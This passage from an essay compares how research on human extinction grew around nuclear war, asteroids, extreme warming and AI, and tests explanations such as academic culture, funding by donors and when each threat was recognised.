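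The gap is clearer for extinction. Climate change is the second-largest subject in Jehn and colleagues' 2025 survey, after AI, but they found only two documents in that group that consider what would count as an existential risk from climate change. One includes anything that threatens the survival and basic needs of an individual, a country or humanity, which is far too broad to single out extinction. The other uses temperature thresholds, classing warming above 3°C as catastrophic and above 5°C as something worse. Experts disagree even about whether climate change could cause a global catastrophe. Baum thinks some earlier work understated the case that it could (*Climate Change, Uncertainty, and Global Catastrophic Risk*, 2024).

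Climate scientists may avoid studying human extinction because it sounds alarmist, which would support the view that academic culture causes the neglect. Or they may avoid it because they think warming is very unlikely to leave nowhere habitable, which would support the view that extinction gets as much study as it deserves. We can't tell which reason is right by counting papers.

### AI

Research on extinction from AI began well before most AI researchers worried about it. Oxford University opened its Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed, in 2005. Sundaram and Mani list four more organisations: the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge and the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, both from 2011, the Global Challenges Foundation from 2012 and the Future of Life Institute from 2014. Not all of them worked mainly on AI. Critch recalled that hardly any AI researchers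 took the risk from AI seriously as late as 2014.

That year Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book on the dangers of AI. Scholars have cited it more often than any of the field's founding texts. In 2015 Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research on keeping AI safe. Open Philanthropy, the foundation that later rescued nuclear winter research, became one of the largest funders of work on the dangers of AI.

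Governments were the last to get involved. In 2022 Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which requires the American government to assess such risks. RAND (2024) assessed six of them: AI, nuclear war, pandemics, asteroids and comets, supervolcanoes, and sudden climate change. Britain held an international summit on AI safety in November 2023 and set up a public institute to test advanced systems, and other countries followed. By October 2026 the *Lancet* commission had listed both nuclear war and the malicious use of AI as extinction risks.

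The absence-of-threat explanation fits AI better than any other case. People came to expect the technology to be dangerous, and research grew, much of it about extinction itself. Jehn and colleagues found that most papers in the AI group deal with extinction, even if they call it existential risk. The order of events fits less well, because philosophers and a few rich donors took up the subject before AI researchers and governments did. A defender can reply that a threat is credible once some informed people believe in it, but by that standard nuclear weapons were a credible threat in 1955.

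Jehn and colleagues found that the shares of the different subjects stayed fairly similar after 2010, while the total number of papers rose about fifteenfold. This is a second reason to doubt that AI was the main cause of the field's growth, since its share should then have gone up. The new interest in AI may still have helped research on all the dangers, because many of the field's founders were worried about AI and the newer work often cites theirs. The data stop in mid-2024, too soon to capture much of the research that followed ChatGPT.

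Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute in April 2024, less than 18 months after the release of ChatGPT, when public interest in the institute's main subject had never been higher. By the institute's account, it had struggled for years with the university's Faculty of Philosophy, which stopped it from hiring and raising money from 2020 and later declined to renew its staff's contracts. That is one side of a dispute, but it fits the view that universities are poorly organised to study extinction. Much of the work on AI had already moved to companies, charities and government institutes, so the closure didn't mean the research was dying out.

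### Comparing the cases

| Threat | When people recognised it | When research grew | Research on extinction itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Fallout in the 1950s, nuclear winter in 1983 | Briefly after 1983, then again from 2007 | A few official judgements and passing remarks |
| Asteroids | A few astronomers from 1941, many scientists after 1980 | Slowly from the 1990s, with most of the money after 2009 | Little on survivors, but the search ruled out most of the danger |
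| Extreme warming | Gradually, with no clear date | A huge field since the 1990s, with less on the highest temperatures | Almost none |
| AI | A few philosophers by 2002, many AI researchers after 2014 | From about 2010 | A large part of the literature |

The absence-of-threat explanation predicts little research before a threat, more research after one, and no neglect of a danger that people plainly recognised. The nuclear case contradicts the third prediction, because eminent scientists warned of extinction in 1955 and almost 30 years passed before anyone studied the most likely way it could happen. The evidence still fits a weaker version of the explanation, that people study dangers more when they come to believe in them. This happened with nuclear winter, asteroids and AI, though with asteroids it took decades.

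People who think nuclear weapons already threatened extinction can cite the 1980s as evidence that the bomb gave scholars something to study. But if the danger was so obvious, they need one of the other views to explain why only a few dozen scientists worked on it and why most of them stopped while the weapons still existed.

Psychological obstacles, weak incentives and the boundaries between disciplines explain the delays fairly well. NASA officials disliked the search for asteroids because it wasn't basic science, American agencies turned down research on nuclear winter, and three nuclear powers voted against a study of nuclear war. These obstacles explain less well why research on extinction by AI grew. Preventing it is as much a public good as preventing extinction by nuclear war, it sounds even more like science fiction, and no existing department was responsible for it. Donors are probably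 a large part of the reason. The field was so small that a handful of wealthy people could change its size, which they couldn't have done for climate science or cancer research.

The view that extinction gets about as much study as it deserves fits asteroids best. Astronomers measured the danger, found most of the large objects and then turned to the small ones. The view fits nuclear war poorly, because hardly anyone did the research that could have justified not studying the risk further.

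### Which came first

There are only four cases, and they aren't independent. The scientists who discovered nuclear winter borrowed their methods from research on asteroids, and one foundation funded work on both nuclear winter and AI. With so little evidence, and no agreement on how soon research should follow a new danger, most explanations can be made to fit.

Recognising a threat is also hard to separate from studying it. People came to fear asteroids because the Alvarezes had analysed a layer of clay, and they came to fear nuclear winter because five scientists had run a computer model. Both fears then led to more research.

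Research may also reduce the threat, which would make the timing even harder to interpret. Robock and colleagues believe that research on nuclear winter helped to end the arms race, and quote the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev saying that the models had been "a great stimulus to us". Scouras and colleagues think there is no definitive evidence that the research had much effect on policy. If Robock and colleagues are right, the threat fell after the 1980s research partly because of that research.

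Sudden events are more informative, because research did not cause them. The fallout from Bikini in 1954 led to the Russell-Einstein manifesto in 1955 and to much research on radiation, but very little on extinction. The comet that hit Jupiter got Congress's attention within days, but NASA took four years to adopt the search for objects that could hit Earth as a goal. The fastest response was to COVID-19, which never came close to threatening the species. In Jehn's survey, the number of new papers on pandemics rose in 2020, while the number on every other danger fell or stayed the same.
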